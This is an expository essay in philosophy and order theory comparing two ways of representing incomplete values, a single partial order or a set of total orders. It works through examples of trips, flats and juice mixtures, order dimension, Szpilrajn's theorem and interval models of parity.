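# Sets of total orders and single partial orders as representations of incomplete values

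## What are incomplete values, and how can they be written down?

Values are incomplete when, for some pairs of options, neither option is better and the two are not equally good. The options can be anything a person might have to rank, such as holidays, careers or public policies. Many theories of rational choice rule out such pairs by assuming what economists call completeness, which means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Anyone who rejects completeness needs another way to write values down, because a single list from best to worst ranks every pair.

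Incomplete values are commonly written down in one of two ways. The first is a single ranking with gaps, meaning that it leaves some pairs of options unranked. The second is a set of rankings without gaps, each of which is permissible, meaning that the values allow someone to hold it. One option then counts as better than another when every ranking in the set places it higher.

The vocabulary varies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two options are "incommensurable" if neither is better and they are not equally good, and "incomparable" only if no positive relation of value holds between them. A choice can be easy even when the options share no unit of measurement, though the word "incommensurable" suggests otherwise. Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, gives the example of someone who loves bananas and hates apples, and so chooses between them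 easily although they have no common unit. The difficulty arises when a person has reasoned as well as she can and still cannot rank either option above the other.

### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that values can be incomplete starts from an ordinary choice, such as one that the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes in *Value Relations* (2008). A traveller who knows plenty about a trip to Australia (x) and a trip to South Africa (y) finds neither better. They might still be equally good, in which case she could toss a coin. A third option, x+, is the trip to Australia with a $100 bonus. Clearly x+ is better than x, but the traveller may well deny that it is better than y, since $100 does not settle a choice between two such different journeys. If x and y were equally good, x+ would be better than y, because any improvement on one of two equals is better than the other.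 So x and y are not equally good.

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. x is neither better nor worse than y.
2. x+ is better than x.
3. x+ is not better than y.
4. If x and y are equally good, then whatever is better than x is also better than y.

Premises 1 to 3 are judgements about the case. Premise 4 is a form of transitivity that relates "better" to "equally good". Informal versions of the argument tend to omit it, but the conclusion depends on it. Someone who is surer of completeness than of transitivity can accept the three judgements about the trips, insist that x and y are equally good, and conclude that premise 4 is false. They must then accept an odd notion of equality, on which two things can be exactly as good as each other and still compare differently with a third.

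The philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument in 2002, but others had made it earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The best-known version about value is Joseph Raz's, from 1986. In his example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one.

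There are rival diagnoses of all these cases. On the ignorance view, x is in fact better than y, or worse, or equally good, and the traveller does not know which. On the vagueness view, whose most influential defender is John Broome, "better than" has borderline cases just as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that x is better than y. Gustafsson (2013) turns indeterminacy directly against the small-improvement argument, which fails, he argues, because some of the comparisons in it might be indeterminate. (Chang's own diagnosis is that x and y stand in a fourth positive relation, parity.)

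The weak point is premise 3. Suppose the traveller's only problem is ignorance. She would still refuse to say that x+ is better than y, since for all she knows y is better than x by more than $100 can make up. The ignorance view therefore predicts her refusal, so the refusal alone is poor evidence for a real gap.

A case where the reasoning is finished and the pair remains unranked would be better evidence. Sen describes a man, Ashraf, who can stop a terrorist group from destroying the historic city of Nineveh, which would kill no one, or from killing a thousand people somewhere else, but not both. Ashraf may think the matter through as far as anyone could and still be unable to judge either option at least as good as the other. Sen calls this incompleteness "assertive", in contrast to "tentative" incompleteness, which more information or thought might remove.

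This does not refute the ignorance view, since its defenders can always reply that Ashraf has missed something. Sen's stronger point is that the burden of proof is on them. Nothing in the logic of orderings makes "x is not better than y" imply "y is at least as good as x", so anyone who insists on the implication has to give a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl among those who find the reason in language. They hold that for any adjective, such as "tall" or "good", one of two things must be at least as tall, or as good, as the other. The dispute remains open, but the formal tools for incomplete values do not depend on its outcome, because they only describe what such values look like if there are any.

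### Ties, gaps and kinds of ordering

A gap is a pair of options that a relation leaves unranked, where neither is better and they are not tied. A tie also has no better option, but ties are transitive, so if y ties with both x and x+, then x ties with x+. Gaps need not be transitive, since the traveller has a gap between y and x and another between y and x+, even though x+ is better than x. No complete ranking of the three trips fits her judgements, even one that allows ties.

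Four kinds of ordering differ in whether they allow ties, gaps, both or neither. In the examples below, ">" means "is better than" and "~" means "is tied with".

| Kind | Ties? | Gaps? | Example with the three trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total order | no | no | x+ > y > x |
| Weak order | yes | no | x+ > x ~ y |
| Partial order | no | yes | x+ > x, with y unranked against both |
| Preorder | yes | yes | x+ ~ x, with y unranked against both |

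The partial order in the table represents the traveller's values. The preorder would represent the values of someone who is just as torn between the two countries but so rich that the $100 makes no difference to her.

A partial order is a "better than" relation that is transitive (if p is better than q and q is better than r, then p is better than r) and never holds in both directions between the same two options. A total order is a partial order that ranks every two different options. A preorder uses "at least as good as" instead, so it can distinguish ties, where each option is at least as good as the other, from gaps, where neither is. Sen stresses that a gap in this sense is a definite result, because "x is at least as good as y" and "y is at least as good as x" are both false, and no question about how x and y compare remains open.

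### One relation or a set of rankings

The direct way to record incomplete values is to list only which options are better than which. For the traveller, the list has a single entry, x+ > x.

Partial orders of this sort arise wherever several things matter at once. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, gives the simplest way to construct one, which applies when someone has decided which things are valuable in a life but not how much each of them counts. One life is better than another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. Sen calls this ranking the "dominance partial ordering". It doesn't rank two lives when one has more health and the other more freedom. Ranking them requires a judgment about the relative importance of health and freedom, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

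The same thought leads to the other representation. Take every judgement of relative importance that is reasonable, write down the complete ranking that each one produces, and keep the whole set. For the three trips, the set might be:

- y > x+ > x
- x+ > y > x
- x+ > x > y

All three rankings place x+ above x, but y is at the top of one, in the middle of another and at the bottom of the third. The intersection of a set of orderings ranks one option above another exactly when every ordering in the set does. Here the intersection contains only x+ > x, which makes it the same as the traveller's partial order.

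Rabinowicz notes that the idea of reading a set of rankings by unanimity goes back at least to Sen's *On Economic Inequality* (1973). Sen called it the intersection approach. His rankings express different value commitments or different aspects of the options. Each ranking is complete, and gaps appear only in the intersection. Economists still build on this idea. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) takes a similar approach, using a set of numerical utility functions instead of rankings. It studies how a society might evaluate climate or pandemic policy when its members disagree about how much inequality matters.

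Part of the appeal of unanimity is that it cannot produce a cycle. If every ranking in the set places p above q and q above r, then every ranking places p above r, so the intersection of transitive rankings is transitive. Majority rule can produce a cycle, as with the rankings p > q > r, q > r > p and r > p > q, where a majority favours p over q, q over r, and r over p. The intersection of those three rankings is empty.

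Each ranking in the set should order the options all things considered, and different rankings should reflect different ways of making trade-offs. Rabinowicz shows why with the example of cars. If one ranking orders cars by speed alone and another by comfort alone, a car that is much faster than another but slightly less comfortable can never come out better overall, so the approach rules out trade-offs.

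Even then there is a puzzle about how opposed rankings can all be legitimate. If each is a judgement about which option is better, and in truth neither x nor y is better, then a ranking that puts x above y is mistaken and has no business in the set. Rabinowicz's solution is to treat the rankings as preferences. It cannot be correct both that x is better than y and that y is better than x, but one person may reasonably prefer x while another reasonably prefers y. On his account, x is better than y when reason requires everyone who is familiar with both to prefer x. (Unlike Sen, he also lets the permissible rankings have gaps of their own.)

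Someone who thinks "better" is vague can use the same set of rankings but treat each one as an acceptable way of making the word precise. If the rankings differ on whether x is better than y, the claim that x is better is neither true nor false on the vagueness view, whereas on Rabinowicz's account it is false. So the same set of rankings can represent either vagueness or incompleteness.

If rankings can contain ties, two ways of combining them can disagree. Suppose a set has two rankings, one with x above y and the other with x and y tied. The intersection does not rank x above y, because only one of the rankings does. A rule modelled on Sen's dominance ordering would call x better, because x is above y in one ranking and below it in neither. Sets of total orders avoid this problem because total orders contain no ties.

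### An example with four flats

A slightly larger case makes it possible to compare the two representations. Someone is looking for a flat and has found four:

- a is in good condition and quiet
- b is in good condition and central
- c is in poor condition and quiet
- d is in poor condition and central

None of them is both quiet and central. Dominance alone yields two comparisons. Flat a is better than c, because both are quiet and a is in better condition, and b is better than d for the same kind of reason. Dominance does not rank a against d, because d has the better location for anyone who wants to be in the centre. Suppose the flat-hunter's values also include the judgement that condition matters more than location. Then a is also better than d, and b is better than c, so both flats in good condition are better than both in poor condition.

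Her values leave open how quiet compares with central, so there are two gaps, one between a and b and the other between c and d.

As a single partial order, her values consist of four comparisons:

a > c, a > d, b > c, b > d

As a set of total orders, they can consist of four rankings:

- a > b > c > d
- a > b > d > c
- b > a > c > d
- b > a > d > c

All four of these orders place a and b above c and d. Two place a above b and two place b above a, and c and d are split in the same way. The intersection therefore contains exactly the four comparisons a over c, a over d, b over c and b over d, with the same two gaps, between a and b and between c and d.

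A set of total orders determines a partial order, which keeps only the comparisons between flats on which all the rankings agree. Conversely, by a theorem of order theory, every partial order is the intersection of some set of total orders. The partial order is usually more compact, but the set contains at least as much information, because the partial order can always be worked out from it. Is anything lost by keeping only the partial order?

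## Can every partial order be rebuilt from total orders?

The theorem that every partial order is the intersection of some set of total orders rests on an older result. Edward Szpilrajn (1930) proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* that every partial order has a linear extension, which is a total order that keeps all of its comparisons and ranks every remaining pair. So however many pairs someone's values leave unranked, at least one complete ranking agrees with every comparison they do make.

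### Finitely many options

When there are finitely many options, there is a simple way to construct a linear extension from the top down:

1. Find an option to which none of the remaining options is better.
2. Write it in the next place on the list and remove it from the set.
3. Repeat until no options remain.

Step 1 never fails. Suppose we start from any remaining option and keep moving to a better remaining option while there is one. We can never return to an option we have left, because by transitivity it would be better than itself, which a partial order rules out. Since there are finitely many options, we must eventually reach one to which no remaining option is better.

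The finished list keeps every comparison in the partial order. If p is better than q, then q cannot leave the set while p is still in it, so p comes earlier on the list.

None of the four flats is better than a or b, so either can go first. If a goes first, b has to go second, because b is better than both c and d, which can then follow in either order. The same is true with a and b swapped. This gives four lists, abcd (short for a > b > c > d), abdc, bacd and badc, which are the rankings already used to represent the flat-hunter's values.

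The flats order has no other linear extensions. In any linear extension, no option is better than the top one, and once the options above a later place are removed, no remaining option is better than the one in that place. The procedure can therefore produce every linear extension. The other 20 of the 24 ways to order four flats each contradict at least one of the flat-hunter's comparisons. For example, cabd places c above a.

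### Infinitely many options

The top-down procedure can fail when there are infinitely many options. If the options are sums of money with no upper limit, every option has a better one, so no option can be picked in step 1. The general proof therefore adds rankings between pairs that the partial order leaves unranked, instead of picking top options.

If a partial order leaves x and y unranked, we can add the comparison x > y without creating a cycle. Any cycle would have to include the new comparison and then lead from y back to x through old comparisons alone. By transitivity, y would then already have been better than x, but the two were unranked. Adding the other comparisons that transitivity now requires gives a larger partial order. Andrikopoulos (2017), in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, specifies that x and everything better than x must go above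 y and everything worse than y.

Filling one gap can therefore settle another. The traveller had a gap between South Africa (y) and Australia (x), and another between y and Australia with the $100 bonus (x+). If she places x above y, she must also place x+ above y, because x+ > x. That leaves three ways to fill both gaps instead of four.

If someone can number the options first, second, third and so on, they can also list all the pairs of options and go through them in order, ranking each pair that is still unranked. They reach every pair after finitely many steps. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) constructs linear extensions this way and so avoids the axiom of choice, the principle that one can pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking.

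Some sets are too large for such a list, so the proof uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. The lemma is applied to the collection of all partial orders that extend the given one. A chain in this collection is a set of these orders in which, of any two, one extends the other. Combining all the comparisons in a chain gives a partial order that is also in the collection, because a cycle would involve only finitely many comparisons and would already have appeared in a single member of the chain. Zorn's lemma then implies that the collection contains a partial order that cannot be extended. This order has no gaps, since filling one would extend it, so it is a total order.

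*To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) instead uses logic, treating a linear extension as a list of requirements and applying the compactness theorem, by which a set of requirements can be met together if every finite part of it can. Each finite part mentions only finitely many options, so the finite proof covers it. Some non-constructive principle is still necessary. *A note on ded κ and the part-whole principle* (2026) cites a 1974 result by Mathias that the usual axioms without choice do not imply that every partial order has a linear extension, even if one assumes that every set has some total order, since that total order need not agree with the comparisons already made.

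This can matter for values. *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* (Fatalini and Serafin, 2026) discusses policies that assign a level of welfare to each of infinitely many people. One policy is at least as good as another if finitely many people can swap places so that everyone is at least as well off under the first policy. This preorder is incomplete because it does not rank a policy that benefits only the odd-numbered people against one that gives the same benefit only to the even-numbered people.

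By Szpilrajn's result for preorders, some complete ranking of the policies keeps every strict comparison. Yet the economist William Zame proved that no such ranking can be "explicitly described", even though the preorder itself can be stated in one sentence. Zame would exclude such rankings from economics. Fatalini and Serafin are more tolerant, and prove that these rankings need strictly less of the axiom of choice than a fair voting system for infinitely many voters does. The problem does not arise for finite sets of options, where the top-down procedure always works.

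### From one total order to a set

A single linear extension ranks pairs that the partial order leaves unranked. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, recovered the partial order from several linear extensions. Their proof also needs a fact they credit to Szpilrajn: if the partial order leaves p and q unranked, some linear extension places p above q and another places q above p. By the argument about cycles, we can add p > q to the partial order and extend the result to a total order, or do the same with q > p instead.

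Now intersect all the linear extensions of a partial order. There are two cases:

- If p is better than q in the partial order, every linear extension places p above q, so the intersection does too.
- If there is a gap between p and q, the linear extensions disagree about them, so the intersection leaves the gap open.

The intersection is therefore exactly the original partial order. This was also true for the flats, where the four linear extensions differ only in how they order a against b and c against d.

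Dushnik and Miller's own proof uses two linear extensions for each gap instead of the whole collection, and often even fewer will do.

Kenneth Arrow proved a stronger version of the fact about gaps, which Andrikopoulos also describes. If no two options in a group are ranked against each other, then however we rank that group, some complete ranking of all the options agrees with both our ranking and the original comparisons. For ten careers with a gap between every two, all 3,628,800 orders are possible. The result requires a gap between every two options in the group, and the traveller's three trips don't meet that condition.

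### Ties

Total orders contain no ties, so no set of them can reproduce values on which two options are equally good, but a set of weak orders, which allow ties, can. Donaldson and Weymark (1998), in *A quasiordering is the intersection of orderings*, proved that every preorder (also called a quasiordering) is an intersection of weak orders. Bossert (1999), in *Intersection Quasi-Orderings*, derived this more briefly from Dushnik and Miller's theorem.

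Suppose a fifth flat, e, is exactly as good as a. Bossert's method groups tied options into bundles, here {a, e}, {b}, {c} and {d}. Tied options compare in the same way with everything else, so the comparisons between bundles are well defined, and they form a partial order without ties. Dushnik and Miller's theorem then gives total orders of the bundles, such as {a, e} > {b} > {c} > {d}. Unpacking the bundles turns each total order into a weak order, here a ~ e > b > c > d. The traveller's x and y can't be bundled this way, because x+ is better than x but not better than y.

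Donaldson and Weymark intersect the relation "at least as good as". One option is at least as good as another in the intersection when it is at least as good in every weak order. This is not the same as counting x as better than y only when every weak order ranks x strictly higher:

| The weak orders in the set | Intersecting "at least as good as" | Requiring strict preference in all |
|---|---|---|
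| All rank x above y | x is better | x is better |
| Some rank x above y, the rest tie them | x is better | neither is better |
| All tie x and y | x and y are tied | neither is better |
| Some rank x above y, others y above x | gap | neither is better |

The two rules disagree about which option is better only when some orders rank one option strictly higher and the rest tie the two. Bossert's weak orders avoid this disagreement because they preserve every strict comparison of the original preorder. The strict rule still gives the same answer for ties and gaps, so anyone who uses it has to record unanimous ties separately.

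Other sets of weak orders can make the disagreement extreme. Heitzig, in *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, states that on a finite set every preorder is an intersection of weak orders with only two levels, a pass level and a fail level. For the flats, four tests are enough:

- pass a, fail the rest
- pass b, fail the rest
- pass a, b and c, fail d
- pass a, b and d, fail c

Each test passes the flats that are at least as good as some particular flat. Intersecting the four "at least as good as" relations gives back the flat-hunter's partial order exactly. If strict preference is required on all four tests, no flat ranks above any other. For example, a passes the first test and c fails it, but both fail the second.

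One remedy is to break the ties. Suppose each flat has a score for size and a score for quiet, and one flat is better than another if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. Ranking by size alone ties flats of the same size, even if one is quieter. Using quiet to break those ties gives one total order, and ranking by quiet first with size as the tie-breaker gives another. Candeal (2023), in *A characterization of two-agent Pareto representable orderings*, shows that the intersection of these two total orders is exactly the original partial order. If the scores can be any real numbers, though, neither total order has a utility function, meaning an assignment of numbers that always gives the better option the higher number. In the size-first order, for example, each size would need its own interval of utilities to fit the differences in quiet, but the number line can't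 hold uncountably many separate intervals. The rankings by size alone and by quiet alone do have utility functions, but they have ties.

The appropriate rule depends on what the orderings represent. If they are the preferences of different people, it is natural to say that x is better than y for the group when some people prefer x and the rest are indifferent. Economists call this the strong Pareto principle, and Donaldson and Weymark applied their theorem to it. On Rabinowicz's account, however, x is better than y only if preferring x is required, and the two are equally good only if indifference is required. If one permissible ordering ties them, indifference is permissible, so x is not better, even if no permissible ordering ranks y above x.

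### Incomplete lists of comparisons

So far the comparisons have been transitive, but the comparisons people state rarely are. Someone may say that p is better than q and q better than r without having compared p and r. Transitivity is sufficient for a complete ranking that respects the comparisons, but not necessary.

*Szpilrajn-type theorems in economics* (Andrikopoulos, 2009) reports Kotaro Suzumura's 1976 finding that a relation extends to a weak order if and only if it is "consistent", meaning that whenever a chain of "at least as good as" judgements leads from p to q, q is not better than p. The missing comparison between p and r above does not violate this condition, but a cycle of the kind that majority rule can produce does.

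The traveller's judgements violate it too if she mistakenly reports her gaps as ties. She would then hold that x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as x+, although x+ is better than x. No weak order can keep all three judgements, so they have no complete extension. If she leaves y unranked, her only comparison is x+ > x, which has several complete extensions.

Suzumura's condition allows the weak order to contain new ties. If someone has said only that p ties with q and q ties with r, any weak order that keeps both judgements has to tie p with r. The stronger condition needed to guarantee an extension without new ties is that every two options in a cycle of "at least as good as" judgements are already tied. Zeller and Stevens (2025) identify this condition in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, with proofs that they checked by computer. They also point out that a theorem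 Bossert and Suzumura present as a generalisation of Szpilrajn's is too weak to yield total orders from partial orders, because it does not rule out new ties. If someone makes only "better than" judgements, a total order that keeps them all exists exactly when the judgements contain no cycle.

### Linear extensions and permissible orderings

Dushnik and Miller's theorem guarantees that every partial order is the intersection of some set of total orders. But those total orders may not be permissible as values, because the proof only requires them to keep the partial order's comparisons, and a ranking can do that while being unreasonable in other ways.

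The order abdc, one of the four linear extensions of the flats order, ranks quiet above a central location for flats in good condition, but below it for flats in poor condition. Someone might rank the flats this way, perhaps because she would spend less time at home in a shabby one. But if her values imply that the importance of quiet does not depend on the condition of the flat, neither abdc nor bacd is permissible. Andrikopoulos makes the more general point that a relation can have a desirable property, such as continuity, that an arbitrary extension lacks. Anyone who wants the extension to have the property needs a further theorem to show that this is possible.

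Heitzig's use of his lemma has a similar problem. He argues that every preorder must count as an admissible preference, because a person may judge options by several criteria at once and any preorder could result. The lemma guarantees that there are criteria with the right intersection, but some of them may be artificial. For example, the test of whether a flat is at least as good as c presupposes the comparisons that the criteria are supposed to explain. A better case for a given preorder would start from criteria that someone has independent reason to care about.

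Rabinowicz works in the opposite direction from the theorem, deriving the comparisons from the permissible orderings. The permissible orderings cannot always be recovered from the comparisons, because different sets of orderings can have the same intersection. If only abcd and badc are permissible orderings of the flats, their intersection is the same partial order as when all four linear extensions are permissible.

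## How many total orders does a partial order need?

The rankings abcd and badc are enough to recover all of the flat-hunter's comparisons. A single ranking is not enough, because it compares every pair of flats and she leaves some pairs uncompared. A realizer of a partial order is a set of linear extensions whose intersection is exactly that order, and the order dimension is the size of the smallest realizer. A total order has dimension one. The flat-hunter's partial order has dimension two, since she needs both rankings.

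A partial order can have many linear extensions and still have a low dimension. The ten unranked careers have 10! = 3,628,800 linear extensions, but any ranking of the ten and its reverse are enough to make a realizer. The two rankings put every pair of careers in opposite orders, so their intersection leaves all 45 pairs unranked.

Dimension also has a meaning in terms of numbers. Anyone can turn a total order of finitely many options into scores by counting places from the bottom. The two rankings of the flats then give each flat two scores:

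| Flat | Score from abcd | Score from badc |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 4 |
| c | 2 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 2 |

One flat is better than another exactly when it is higher on both scores. Flat a is higher than d on both, but a and b are each higher on one, so neither is better than the other. Sorting the options by each score gives back the total orders, provided no score contains ties. So the dimension is the smallest number of scores each option needs for "better" to mean "higher on every score". With two scores, each option is a point in the plane, and a better option lies further right and higher up. *Exact exponential algorithms for two poset problems* (2019) calls this relation point domination.

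This limits what an objective with several reward components can express. In machine learning, a reward is a number that tells a training process how good an outcome is. A scalar reward, with one number per outcome, leaves no gaps. A designer who wants gaps could use several numbers, perhaps one for how helpful an answer is and one for how safe it is, and count an outcome as better only if it is higher on all of them. With k components, this rule can represent values of dimension k or less. If the values have a higher dimension, no adjustment of the numbers will help, and the designer needs another component. (Adding the components together would produce a scalar reward again, with no gaps.)

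### Six items that need three orders

Rabinowicz takes from the mathematician Peter Fishburn an example that two total orders cannot represent. It has six items, which he calls x+, y+, z, x, y and u. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, describes some drinks that fit it. Of apple, orange and pineapple juice, none is better than another. A mixture of two juices is better than either of them on its own, but not better than the third juice, which has a rather different taste. If no mixture is better than another mixture, the drinks match Rabinowicz's items:

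| Item | Drink | Better than |
|---|---|---|
| x+ | apple and pineapple | x, u |
| y+ | orange and pineapple | y, u |
| z | apple and orange | x, y |
| x | apple | nothing |
| y | orange | nothing |
| u | pineapple | nothing |

There are six comparisons here and nine gaps. Rabinowicz obtains them from three orderings:

- x+ > z > x > y+ > u > y
- y+ > z > y > x+ > u > x
- x+ ~ y+ > u > z > x ~ y

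All three orderings place x+ above x and u, y+ above y and u, and z above x and y. The first two rank eight of the nine remaining pairs in opposite ways. They both place z above u in the ninth, so the third ordering is needed to place u above z. The third ordering is only a weak order because it contains two ties. The first two already rank the tied pairs in opposite ways, so breaking the ties in any way gives three total orders with the same intersection.

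No two total orders could do the same job. For each mixture, at least one order in the realizer has to place the missing juice above it, or the mixture would come out better than all three juices. But no order can do this for two mixtures at once. Suppose one order placed pineapple above apple-orange and also orange above apple-pineapple. Since each mixture is better than its ingredients, the order would have to run

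pineapple > apple-orange > orange > apple-pineapple > pineapple,

which is a cycle. The same happens with any other two mixtures, so three mixtures need three orders.

Which orders are in the set also matters. The six items have 48 linear extensions, and 36 of them place all three mixtures above all three plain juices. Even all 36 together are not a realizer, because their intersection ranks every mixture above every juice. A realizer must include at least three of the other 12, one for each mixture.

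Order theorists call this structure the standard example S3. For any n of two or more, Sn has n juices and n mixtures. Each mixture leaves out a different juice and is better than all the other juices. The argument about cycles shows that Sn needs n orders. *Cliquewidth and dimension* (2023) credits this family, and the observation that Sn has dimension n, to Dushnik and Miller. A partial order that contains Sn has dimension at least n, because a realizer for all the options also has to work for those in Sn. A designer who finds six outcomes related like the drinks in S3 knows that two reward components are too few, however many other outcomes there are. Since n can be as large as we like, no fixed number of components is enough for all possible values.

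Representing someone's values can take more components than there are attributes that matter. Rabinowicz's own illustration of the six items uses small differences in three attributes, but two attributes are enough for a partial order of dimension three. If one option is better than another only when it has more of some attribute and no less of any, k attributes never require more than k orders, because we can rank by each attribute in turn and use the others to break ties. But people also make judgements about trade-offs, and these can raise the dimension. Suppose six options differ in two attributes, and for any two of them, the one with more of the first attribute has less of the second. Dominance leaves them all unranked, which is a partial order of dimension two. Someone could then judge that some trade-offs are worth making and others are not, in the same pattern as the drinks. Her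 values would have dimension three, so one reward component per attribute would be too few to represent them.

### Bounds and computation

*Tree-width and dimension* (2013) gives two upper limits on dimension that Toshio Hiraguchi proved. The first is the width of the partial order, the largest number of options with a gap between every two of them. Hiraguchi's proof relies on Dilworth's theorem that a partial order of width w can be divided into w chains. A chain is a group in which every two options are ranked.

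One way to complete the argument is to build a linear extension for each chain, listing options from the top down and choosing one from outside the chain whenever the partial order allows it. A member of the chain is then listed only when it is better than every remaining option, so any option unranked against it is already above it. If p and q are unranked against each other, they belong to different chains, so the list for p's chain places q above p and the list for q's chain places p above q. For the flats, the chains a > c and b > d give the lists badc and abcd.

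The width can greatly exceed the dimension. It is ten for the ten unranked careers, which need only two orders.

Hiraguchi's second limit is half the number of options, rounded down, when there are at least four options. Ten options therefore never need more than five total orders. Five juices and the five mixtures of four of them need five, even though they have only 17,280 linear extensions, far fewer than the ten careers have.

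*Standard Examples as Subposets of Posets* (2013) cites a result by Bogart and Trotter that, among partial orders with at least eight options, only the standard examples have a dimension of exactly half the number of options. Biró, Hamburger and colleagues (2014) prove in *Forcing Posets with Large Dimension to Contain Large Standard Examples* that a partial order with many options and a dimension close to the maximum must contain a large standard example.

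Working out the exact dimension can be hard. Efficient tests exist for whether a partial order has dimension at most two, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the question is NP-complete for any limit of three or more. An efficient method for every case would therefore also solve many other problems that seem intractable. Felsner and Mustață (2015), in *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem*, show that testing for dimension three remains NP-complete even if the options have only two levels, as the drinks do. According to *Parameterized and Approximation Algorithms for Boxicity* (2012), no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an estimate within a factor of, say, n^0.99 for n options, unless NP = ZPP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem in NP.

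These results concern the worst case, and for a dozen options a computer can find the smallest realizer by search. A realizer also doesn't have to be the smallest to be usable, and the construction from chains gives one with as many orders as the width.

Counting linear extensions is also difficult. In 1991 Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved the problem #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* (2018) proves that the problem remains #P-complete for partial orders of dimension two. So even when two orders determine the whole set of linear extensions, there may be no quick way to compute its size.

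The standard method for counting linear extensions takes roughly 2^n steps for n options. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than $2^n$* (2026) reduces this to about 1.791^n. For 30 options, that is some 39 million steps instead of a billion, ignoring smaller factors. The survey *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) notes that counting is much faster when the width is small, and it also describes methods for drawing linear extensions at random. A random sample is enough to estimate, for example, how often one option comes above another.

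### One interval per option

In 2004, as part of an account of parity, the philosopher Joshua Gert proposed a more compact way to record someone's values than a set of rankings. He gave each option a single interval containing all the strengths with which it is permissible to prefer it. In an example from Rabinowicz, x has the interval from 10 to 40 and y the interval from 5 to 30. Neither is better, because it is permissible to prefer x with strength 30 and y with strength 10, or x with strength 10 and y with strength 30.

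Gert's "range rule" makes x better than y exactly when the lowest strength for x is greater than the highest for y. Mathematicians call a relation of this form an interval order. Andrikopoulos (2020), in *On hybric order dimensions*, traces the idea to Norbert Wiener's work on time, in which one event precedes another if it ends before the other begins.

The range rule can represent the traveller's three trips. For example, x (Australia) could have the interval from 10 to 20, x+ (Australia with the $100 bonus) the interval from 21 to 31, and y (South Africa) the interval from 5 to 40. But suppose that we add y+, a trip to South Africa with its own $100 bonus, which is better than y but not better than x. Rabinowicz shows that no intervals fit all four trips:

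1. Since x+ is better than x, the lowest strength for x+ is greater than the highest for x. Likewise, the lowest for y+ is greater than the highest for y.
2. Either the highest strength for x is at least as great as the highest for y, or the reverse.
3. If x has the greater or equal maximum, then the lowest strength for x+ is also greater than the highest for y, so x+ is better than y.
4. If y has the greater or equal maximum, then y+ is better than x for the same reason.

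Both conclusions contradict the traveller's judgements. If event A precedes event B and event C precedes event D, we should expect that either A precedes D or C precedes B, but values need not follow the corresponding rule.

The two orders x+ > x > y+ > y and y+ > y > x+ > x are enough to represent the four trips, so high dimension is not the trouble. The trips form the standard example S2. *Tree-width and dimension* cites Fishburn's theorem that interval orders are exactly the partial orders that do not contain S2, so the trips are not an interval order.

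Interval orders can have any dimension, as Bogart, Rabinovich and Trotter proved in the 1970s. They considered all the intervals whose ends are whole numbers from 0 to n. Two intervals that share an end, such as 1 to 4 and 4 to 6, are unranked, so some order in the realizer has to place the lower interval above the higher one. If n is large enough for a given number of orders, Ramsey's theorem implies that one order would have to do this twice in a row, placing the interval from r to s above the interval from s to t, and that one above the interval from t to u, for some r < s < t < u. But the interval from t to u lies entirely above the one from r to s, so the order would contradict the range rule. By their calculation, the 78 intervals between 0 and 11 already need four total orders. The range rule can therefore represent some partial orders of dimension four but not the four trips, which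 have dimension two.

According to Rabinowicz, the mistake is that the rule requires an improvement to move the interval too far. Adding a $100 bonus to a trip should not make the weakest permissible preference for it stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the same trip without the bonus. If the interval for the original trip runs from 10 to 30, the interval for the improved trip should run from about 11 to 31. This suggests a weakened range rule, on which one option is better than another if both ends of its interval are higher.

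The weakened rule in effect gives each option two scores, one for each end of its interval, so it cannot represent a partial order of dimension three or more. It can represent every finite partial order of dimension one or two, because we can add a large constant to every option's second score so that it always exceeds the first, and then treat the two scores as the ends of an interval. It can therefore represent the flats and the four trips, but not the six drinks.

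Chang reaches the same limit without using dimension. Under her Pareto Interval Rule, a variant of the weakened rule, three options that are unranked against one another must have nested intervals. The widest interval has the highest top and the narrowest has the highest bottom, so anything better than those two options is also better than the one in between. The drinks are a counterexample, because for any two of the juices there is a mixture that is better than both but not better than the third. Chang also proves that, given some plausible assumptions, hers is the only interval rule that allows parity, so choosing a different interval rule would not solve the problem.

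The weakened rule has another defect, even for a single pair of options. If the plain trip has the interval from 10 to 30 and the improved trip the interval from 11 to 31, a strength of 25 is permissible for the plain trip and a strength of 15 for the improved one. Someone who had both would prefer the worse trip, and the intervals do not rule out this combination. In a later article, Rabinowicz calls the interval model "atomistic" for this reason. A set of rankings avoids the problem because each ranking covers all the options together, and every ranking can place the improved trip above the plain one.

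In *Parity, Preference and Puzzlement*, Gert (2015) accepts that his original model had serious formal problems and offers an improved interval model. He puts more weight on the account of practical rationality from which he derives the model than on the model itself, and he regards his view as supporting, and supported by, those of Chang and Rabinowicz.

### Smallest realizers and permissible orderings

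A partial order can have many smallest realizers, so a smallest realizer need not list all the rankings that someone's values permit, or only those. The flats have two smallest realizers. One consists of abcd and badc. The other consists of abdc and bacd, which are both impermissible if the importance of quiet does not depend on the condition of the flat. The ten careers have 1,814,400 smallest realizers, since any ranking forms one when paired with its reverse. Alphabetical order and its reverse are one such pair, but a person who cannot rank the careers is not thereby limited to those two rankings.

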